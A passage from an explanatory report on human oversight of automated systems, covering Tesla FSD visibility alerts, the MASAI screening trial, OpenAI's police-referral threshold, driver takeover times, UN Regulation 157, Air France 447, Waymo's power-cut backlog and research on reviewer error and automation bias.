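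Designers can add a separate check for novelty, which compares each case with the training data. It will usually catch a garbled recording, but it is less likely to catch a familiar word used for an unfamiliar emergency, because the call still resembles the training data. The ambulance service should therefore also compare every cardiac arrest its crews find with the urgency band the tool gave the call. This is too late to help that patient, but designers can use the result to write a new fixed rule for later calls.

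### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers and brakes while the driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone to see the road. Low sun, fog and dust can blind the cameras. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver. The software therefore has to detect the cameras' failure using information from those same cameras.

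The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining this in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA has reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

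On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* notes that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025, Tesla told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

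The agency's next questions were largely about how Tesla had set the trigger. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asked how long the software takes to recognise fog or glare, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and what confidence value sets off each alert. It asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and what Tesla had given up in exchange. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Without the chime, false alerts annoy drivers less, but a driver who is looking away may miss a real one. NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras.

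Tesla tells drivers to supervise at all times, but they can't tell how much visibility the cameras have lost in fog, even when they can see the fog themselves. Tesla's publicity may also lead them to overestimate the system. In its letter, NHTSA lists a post in which Tesla claimed that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether the claim is accurate.

The inquiry was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on alerts, false detections and "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response in August 2025 (*Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025), so the public may never see some of the new answers.

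Nine crashes can't show how often the warning fails, because nobody has published how often it worked. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently. The late alerts are still a serious design problem. A car could compare its camera data with data from a sensor that fog affects less, or slow down automatically as visibility falls, to give the driver more time to respond.

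### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial shows that sending cases to people according to risk can work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to a process in which software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

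Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the new process cut the number of readings by 44 percent, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women, so these figures alone are not enough to conclude that the process was safer.

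Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *The Lancet*. There were 1.55 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. That 12 percent difference could be chance, since the data fit anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial still met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 percent. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with the software and 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

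At least one person still read every woman's examination, which is probably why this was a safe place to start. Even when the software confidently scored a cancer as low risk, one person read the images instead of two. The trial can't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk examinations, or how much of the benefit came from the routing rather than the marks on the images. It also tested only one program, in one country's screening service. But few other deployers have run a randomized comparison of their trigger with the old process and then waited two years to count the cases it missed.

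### Letting software escalate but not refuse

Some deployers could avoid much of the difficulty of choosing a threshold by limiting what the software may do alone. Under one-way automation, a system may escalate a case, approve it or put it in a queue, but only a person may refuse it. California's rule on medical denials works this way. The ambulance tool could raise a call's urgency by itself, but would need a dispatcher's agreement to lower the urgency or close the call.

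In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) applies the idea to humanitarian aid, where budgets are shrinking and software increasingly ranks the households that need help. In a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest people, the software missed 53 percent of eligible households in the rural evaluation. Nowak's rule lets the system build a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". He trained his model only on a synthetic population and compared its scores with data from four real household surveys, but neither step shows how reviewers would treat its queue.

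The weakness of one-way automation is that people can be refused help because of their place in a queue, without anyone deciding to refuse them. If an agency can help 1,000 families and the software ranks a family 5,000th, that family gets nothing, even though its file is still marked "awaiting review". A deployer can reduce this risk by setting a maximum wait, after which a person must look at the case whatever its rank, and by regularly reviewing some files from the bottom of the queue.

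Escalation can also be the dangerous choice, as it was with Patriot and the gun alert at Kenwood High School. The designer has to decide which error is worse before choosing which action the software may take alone, and in some cases both errors are grave.

### The account OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026 an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had banned her account in June 2025. According to a letter from the company's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account for breaking the rules but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible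 and imminent planning" of violence.

The automated trigger had therefore worked, and a person had looked at the case. It went no further because it did not meet OpenAI's threshold for referring cases to the police. The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found that account only after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible over the previous several months, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in the conversation before concluding that violence may be imminent. She said the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, kept the basic standard of notifying police when conversations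 indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company had lowered the evidence it required but still required the danger to be imminent, which is hard to establish months before an attack.

It isn't clear when the change took effect. Global News asked OpenAI for the date several times and got no answer. If the change came before the shooting, the company could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned. Canada's AI minister said afterwards that OpenAI would do this, but the company did not specifically confirm it, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Any deployer that lowers a threshold should recheck its old cases against the new one, since some of the people involved may still be dangerous or in danger.

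In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province alleges that the company's review team recommended telling the police and that its leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia. It has also refused to give the province the conversations, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were.

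The province argues in its filing that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but the cost rule shows why OpenAI couldn't simply report everyone it flagged. If one flagged account in 10,000 belonged to a future attacker, reporting them all would send police to 9,999 other people for each attacker, including novelists and teenagers venting anger, and some of those visits could end badly. The reports might also discourage people from discussing violent thoughts anywhere that someone could help them. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) favors openness about how AI companies handle such cases over more reports to the police.

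OpenAI could publish how many accounts its reviewers consider for referral, how many they refer, and how often the police find a real danger. Outsiders could then estimate *p* and the harm done by false reports, which they now have to guess. A company could also add steps between a ban and a call to the police, such as a second review by a threat-assessment specialist who could refer the case even if the company's managers disagreed.

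## Handing over control when only seconds remain

OpenAI's reviewers had months to look again at the Tumbler Ridge account, but a driver whose car signals her to take over on a motorway may have less than ten seconds. She may not know how fast she is going or what is in the next lane.

### The stages of a handover

To take over safely, an operator has to notice the alert, look up, understand the situation, choose a response, carry it out, and confirm who now has control. Suppose a driver is reading on her phone when her car detects that roadworks have closed its lane. A chime sounds, and she looks up, sees the cones and a lorry beside her, and works out that she can't change lanes. She decides to brake, presses the pedal, and checks the display to make sure the car has stopped steering. The stages overlap, since she may reach for the wheel while she is still looking for the problem.

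A car can easily detect hands on the wheel, but they are poor evidence that the driver understands the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and distinguishes being physically ready to drive from consciously controlling the car. It reports that drivers take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. If drivers grip the wheel about as quickly in a complicated scene as in a simple one, their grip isn't evidence that they have understood the scene.

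Liang and colleagues therefore measure takeover time up to the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent of the way. Such an input is better evidence that the driver has taken control than a grip on the wheel, but it doesn't show that the response is safe, because a driver can react promptly and still steer into the lorry.

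### How long drivers take

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. The drivers took over whenever the car asked, sometimes while busy with another task. This took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Drivers with another task were slower and varied more. None of the requests was urgent, so the slowest driver may have been in no hurry. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton argues that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

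The largest collection of results comes from Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, who combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study:

| Condition | Effect on the average takeover time |
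|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Having closed eyes beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Getting an alert by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |

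The last row means that people take longer when they have more time. A short average time from an urgent experiment may therefore reflect haste as much as skill. Liang and colleagues found that drivers with little time respond quickly but badly, and often overreact. With too much notice, drivers may treat the request as a false alarm and ignore it.

Researchers disagree about the size of some effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues found a saving of 0.58 seconds, only about a fifth of their overall average takeover time. The two reviews also have conflicting findings on whether traffic lengthens or shortens takeover time. Both support giving an alert, but a designer who needs an exact figure will have to test her own car.

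### The slowest drivers

Average takeover times don't show which drivers are most likely to crash. Takeover times are skewed, with many drivers taking two or three seconds and a few taking much longer. Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with averages, so some of their participants must have been far slower than the published figures. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

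A rough calculation shows how long the slow tail could be. In the 14 studies that gave both figures, the mean was about 1.123 times the median. Suppose individual times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The ratio of mean to median is then exp(*σ*²/2), where *σ* is the spread of the logarithms, so *σ* is about 0.48. The table applies this spread to the overall average and to the higher average of 3.61 seconds for drivers holding a device:

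| | All conditions | Holding a device |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.7 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| One driver in 20 takes longer than | 5.4 seconds | 7.1 seconds |
| One in 100 takes longer than | 7.4 seconds | 9.9 seconds |
| One in 1,000 takes longer than | 10.7 seconds | 14.2 seconds |

These figures are estimates from an assumed curve, not measurements. The last row is the least certain because few experiments include enough people to check it, but it matters most to a manufacturer. If its cars issue a million takeover requests a year, a delay that affects one driver in 1,000 will happen about 1,000 times.

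Almost all the experiments took place in simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Volunteers in a simulator are in no danger and know they will have to take over. They also haven't spent six months watching the car drive perfectly. More realistic simulators did not produce clearly different average takeover times, which is somewhat reassuring, but even the best simulators share these problems.

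Takeover times in real cars can be shorter as well as longer. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers, reported by four manufacturers, that took an average of 1.14 seconds. Such short times would make sense if the drivers were ready to intervene, but a commuter watching a film is not ready.

### Testing whether a person has enough time

A designer can use these figures to decide whether a person can be the safeguard at all. Let *H* be the time from the alert to the harm, *A* the time the action itself needs to work, and *T* the time a slow but typical operator takes to respond. The operator can prevent the harm only if

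*H* − *A* > *T*

If this is false, the system needs a fallback that works without the operator. A reasonable choice for *T* is the time within which 99 of 100 ordinary operators respond, though a system that frequently hands over control needs a stricter standard.

Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h alerts its driver to a stationary vehicle 250 metres ahead. At 36 metres per second, it would hit the vehicle in 6.9 seconds. Hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 82 metres, so the driver has 4.7 seconds to start braking. The average driver in the earlier table would do so with two seconds to spare, but about one driver in 12 would be too late, as would more than one in five of those holding a phone. A designer who looked only at the average would approve the car despite this risk. The car should start braking by itself, whether or not it also alerts the driver.

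The operator's time to respond begins when the alert reaches her, so any delay in detecting the danger leaves her less time to act. Late detection used up most of the available time in the cars covered by the US inquiry into Tesla's camera warnings.

### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has a rule for this kind of handover. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. The roads must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the car needs the driver back, it issues a "transition demand":

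| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, turns off any film or game on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration |
| From 10 seconds | Begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not responded |
| During the manoeuvre | Turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |

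At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in the ten-second period. Braking to a stop at the normal limit takes another nine seconds and 160 metres, so the car could travel some 520 metres if the driver doesn't respond to the demand. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it.

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins the stopping manoeuvre, and the driver can still take over while it is slowing down. On the rough figures given earlier, about one in 110 drivers holding a device would need more than ten seconds. Under the regulation, their cars would come to a stop instead of crashing.

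The car must also carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself, with full braking if necessary, when avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 metres per second squared or more. In principle this passes the time-budget test, because safety doesn't depend on the driver when only a few seconds remain.

Under the regulation, while the car is signalling the driver to take over, it may release control when she takes hold of the wheel, but only if it confirms that she is attentive, for instance because she is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors. She can also take over by steering firmly, or by holding the wheel and using the pedals. She may be looking at the road and still not know why the alarm sounded. Automatic emergency braking must stay on after the handover.

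The car detects a sleeping driver by checking for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If it finds fewer than two, it warns her for up to 15 seconds before it must demand that she take over. A sleeping driver could therefore travel for 45 seconds, or about 1.6 kilometres, before the ten-second period starts. This is acceptable only if the car can drive itself throughout.

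The hardest case is a severe failure of the car or its driving system. The car may then begin to stop at once, but under the regulation it may no longer be able to meet all the requirements. The driver gets the least notice in this case, even though it is when her help is needed most. Stopping can also be dangerous, since the car may stop in a traffic lane if it can't reach anywhere safer. For speeds above 60 km/h, the regulation requires the car to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which makes a stop on the hard shoulder more likely.

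These rules took effect in January 2023, and the Council of the EU listed further changes to them for possible adoption in June 2026. That month, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Air France 447

A crew can have far more than ten seconds and still not understand what it has taken over. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice then formed in the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings became unreliable, and the autopilot switched off without notice. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

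| Time since the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| About 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the flying pilot keeps raising the nose |
| 1 minute 32 seconds | The other co-pilot takes control, and the first takes it back almost immediately |
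| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Before the stall, the crew needed to do very little, because the aircraft would have stayed nearly level without strong inputs. The flying pilot took control within moments, so he would have done very well on a test of reaction time.

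The crew struggled to understand what was happening. The flight controls had changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and the BEA thought the flying pilot might not have grasped what this meant. Messages appeared in quick succession, and the other co-pilot read them out in a disorganised way. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to trigger it.

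The confirmation stage also failed. The second co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority, but his colleague took it back without a word. Later both pilots moved their sidesticks at the same time. When the captain came in, the co-pilots told him that they had lost control and tried everything, but they couldn't clearly explain how it had happened.

Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but they knew the scenario in advance, so it did not prepare them for the surprise. They had also practised stalls, but at about 10,000 feet, where the aircraft has a much wider margin before the warning sounds. The BEA concluded that this training was not appropriate to the situation they met. As in the Boeing simulator tests, the pilots faced several confusing problems after rehearsing a single clear one.

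In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Flight AF447, reversing a 2023 acquittal (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The verdict is not final, and Airbus announced the same day that it would appeal to France's highest court (Airbus, *AF447 Flight*, 2026).

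### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Even an alert, well-trained remote operator can respond too late if hundreds of vehicles need her at once. Waymo runs driverless taxis whose software can ask remote staff for advice. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. A few days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had caused a backlog and some delays.

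Waymo (2026) gave fuller figures to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55. Some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion rather than at dark signals, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

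*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stopped Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

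Waymo had also said that pausing the service kept its cars from adding to the congestion. But the city received most of its reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The city admits that it did not design its records for this purpose and can't fully separate the cars' effect from the power cut's. The ambulance and hotline records are still specific enough to show that the delays affected people who needed help.

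Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. The fleet normally sends ten requests a minute, so nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by ten every minute. After half an hour it holds 300 requests, and a new one will wait 15 minutes, even though each takes only 30 seconds to answer.

In the time-budget test, *T* therefore has to include the wait for a free operator. The fallback also has to work for the whole fleet. Stopping and waiting at a junction is probably sensible for one car, but dozens of cars doing it can block an ambulance and each other. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

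Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a company director explained that cars in a marked region will no longer need to contact remote staff at each dark signal. One person can in effect answer for a whole district in advance, which should shorten the queue. But this also removes the check at individual junctions, including the few where a request for help would have been justified. Marking a region as blacked out is now a critical decision of its own and belongs in the register.

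The mobile network is another weak point. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Extra staff can't help a car that can't reach them, so the car needs a way to clear the road without a response from them.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

A driver can also take control without any request from the system. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove straight through the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

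It is not known why he pressed the accelerator. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that he said he had "passed out". Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla. Engadget writes that pressing the accelerator disabled the system, but the NTSB says only that the driver overrode it. The difference matters because an overridden system may still be running in the background, able to steer or to take over again when the driver lifts his foot. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of the crash.

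If the driver did lose consciousness, the car gave priority to a person who was not driving. Of the six stages of a handover, only the action would have taken place, without the driver first noticing or understanding the situation. If he pressed the pedal deliberately or by mistake, checking his attention might have made no difference, but limiting acceleration towards a house might have helped.

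Regulation 157 has more cautious rules for the accelerator. Pressing it may override the car's speed control, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements. Pressing it also starts a transition demand. The car may reduce or ignore the input if it detects that a collision is about to result. These rules apply to a different kind of system, used on motorways, so Tesla did not have to follow them in Katy.

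Letting software overrule the driver is also risky. Someone whose car has stopped on a railway crossing needs the accelerator to work, even if the software has mistaken the barrier for a wall. A designer could always allow gentle acceleration, but require more evidence that the driver intends it before allowing full power towards an obstacle on a slow street. She would have to test that rule both in emergencies where the driver presses the accelerator by mistake and in those where the driver needs it to escape.

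### A checklist for handover designs

A reviewer can use the following checks before release and again after any change to the alerts, the operator's other duties or the size of the fleet. A design that doesn't give the operator enough time to take over needs an automatic fallback, however clear its alerts are.

| What to check | The design fails if |
|---|---|
| Time available, measured from the alert to the last moment when action would work | The designer counts from the first appearance of the danger, or leaves out the time needed to brake or turn |
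| Response times of ordinary operators in the worst state the system permits | The evidence consists of averages, trained staff or people who knew that a failure was coming |
| The alert | It relies on sight alone, or does not tell the operator what has failed and what still works |
| Understanding | Nobody has paused a test just after the takeover and asked the operator what was wrong |
| Transfer of control | Two people, or a person and the system, can each believe that the other is in control |
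| Accidental takeover | A slumped driver or a slip of the foot can take control without any further check |
| Protections after the handover | Emergency braking or a similar safeguard switches off when the person takes over |
| Simultaneous requests | The designer has tested one vehicle at a time, or assumed that the network will be working |
| No response | The fallback leaves people in danger, or is safe for one vehicle but not for hundreds |

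## Making human review effective when there is time

A doctor checking an insurer's proposed denial may have ten minutes, and a police officer checking a risk rating may have a day. Both have far longer than a driver on a motorway but can still miss the software's errors. Reviewers also make their own errors, so a deployer who counts only the errors they catch will overrate them.

### How review can add errors

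Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. If *e* is 2 percent, *c* is 40 percent and *w* is 1 percent, the result is about 2.2 percent, slightly worse than the software alone. The table shows what the same reviewer would do to 10,000 outputs from better and worse software:

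| Software's errors | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 690 |
| 200 | 120 | 98 | 218 |
| 50 | 30 | About 100 | About 130 |

The reviewer reduces errors when working with the worst software but more than doubles them when working with the best. Her review helps only if the software's error rate is above about 2.4 percent. A deployer who upgrades the software therefore needs to measure the effect of review again, because a reviewer who helped before the upgrade may now be adding errors.

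The formula counts all errors equally, but some usually do more harm than others. In the middle row she corrects 80 errors and adds 98, so the review is still worthwhile if a corrected error would have done more than about 1.2 times as much harm as an added one. If she reviews the ambulance tool's urgency bands and may only raise them, her mistakes send ambulances to people who could have waited. Some of her mistakes will leave a dying patient in the queue if she may also lower bands.

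### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer can correct an error only if the information she has reveals it, she notices it, and she is able and willing to change the result. Suppose that information reveals 70 percent of the errors, she notices 70 percent of those, and she acts on 80 percent of the ones she notices. Because the rates multiply, even these fairly high figures give a *c* of only 39 percent.

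Missing information sets a ceiling that effort can't raise, as with the two matching calls from the tower block.

A high caseload has a similar effect. A reviewer with 120 cases in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 of them, or 40 percent. Even if she catches nine in ten of the errors in those, *c* will be 36 percent.

Automation bias affects even people who have the time and information they need. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from about 82 to 46 percent, so experience reduced the bias but did not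 eliminate it.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres began using it for other patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the change and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

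Disagreeing with the system can also be harder and riskier for the reviewer than agreeing. If an override requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, and acceptance requires one click, a tired reviewer will accept the doubtful cases. Overruling a rating also puts her career at more risk, because she can blame the software for a wrong rating she accepted. If she overrules a low risk rating and nothing happens, she has wasted a patrol, and if she overrules a high one and someone dies, the decision is recorded as hers.

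### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an unusually large experiment on this problem by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods. In a simulated remote-monitoring task, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each viewed the vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details of ten patients, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

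The participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes pointing out the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100 percent. If the researchers measured performance as the gap in concern between the two groups of patients, a fall that large would mean participants worried more about the patients who were safe.

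When the predictions were wrong, participants could see evidence against them in the vital signs on the screen. In some conditions, notes also pointed to data that did not support the prediction. But the notes had very little influence, and the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, outweighed everything else. This suggests that designers can't rely on an explanation beside the output to keep reviewers alert.

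Most of the participants were students, and none could check on the patient in person. The researchers also chose the misleading cases deliberately, so the experiment can't measure how often hospital nurses would encounter one. It does show that a reviewer's value can depend heavily on the output she is reviewing. A test that used only typical outputs would have shown these participants improving. Morey and his colleagues recommend testing people and software together, with good, mediocre and poor outputs.

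### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, software alone and the two together. The effects below are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

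| Comparison | Effect of combining |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| With whichever was better alone, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| With whichever was better alone, when creating something such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| With whichever was better alone, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| With whichever was better alone, when that was the software | −0.54 |

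The first two rows cause much confusion because a deployer can truthfully report that software improves its staff's decisions even when the software alone would have done better.

Combining people with software helped most on tasks where people were better than the software to begin with. One research team used the same interface and equally accurate software for several tasks. The software was right 73 percent of the time both in sorting images of birds and in spotting fake hotel reviews. People sorted the birds correctly 81 percent of the time, and together they reached 90 percent. On the hotel reviews, people were right only 55 percent of the time, and together they reached 69 percent, which was worse than the software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

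The review formula gives a rough idea of how people's reviews changed the results in each task. In the bird task, review lowered the error rate from the software's 27 percent to 10 percent, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. In the hotel review task, the error rate rose from 27 percent to 31 percent, so people must have overturned at least 5 percent of the software's correct answers.

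Neither explanations nor displays of the software's confidence made a significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, offer a possible reason. They went back to the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to learn when the software was wrong.

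When people got feedback, they and the software together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (−0.17), though the true effect could be zero in either case. The difference was larger where the software gave explanations (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about those studies may have caused the difference. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that would settle whether feedback was the cause.

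These results apply imperfectly to critical decisions. Most of the tasks put no one in danger, and many participants were crowdworkers. The experiments generally measured average accuracy, but a reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she catches the few errors that would kill someone. Results also varied enormously between experiments. But software has improved a great deal since 2023, so the last row of the table probably describes more jobs now than it did then.

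### Green's critique of oversight rules

Many laws assume that a human reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty software look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. The agency and the vendor can both blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

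Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine and approve that justification. The EU's AI Act falls short of this standard because neither Article 14, on designers, nor Article 26, on deployers, requires anyone to measure how many errors the human overseers catch.

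One objection is that an imperfect reviewer may still be better than none. The +0.64 in the table doesn't settle this, because it is a comparison with people working alone, and a deployer deciding whether a reviewer makes its software safe needs a comparison with the software alone. Green's proposal is also slow, and the delay will lead to deaths if the software is better than the staff it would assist. For a critical decision, though, a short trial with past cases would usually answer his main question within weeks.

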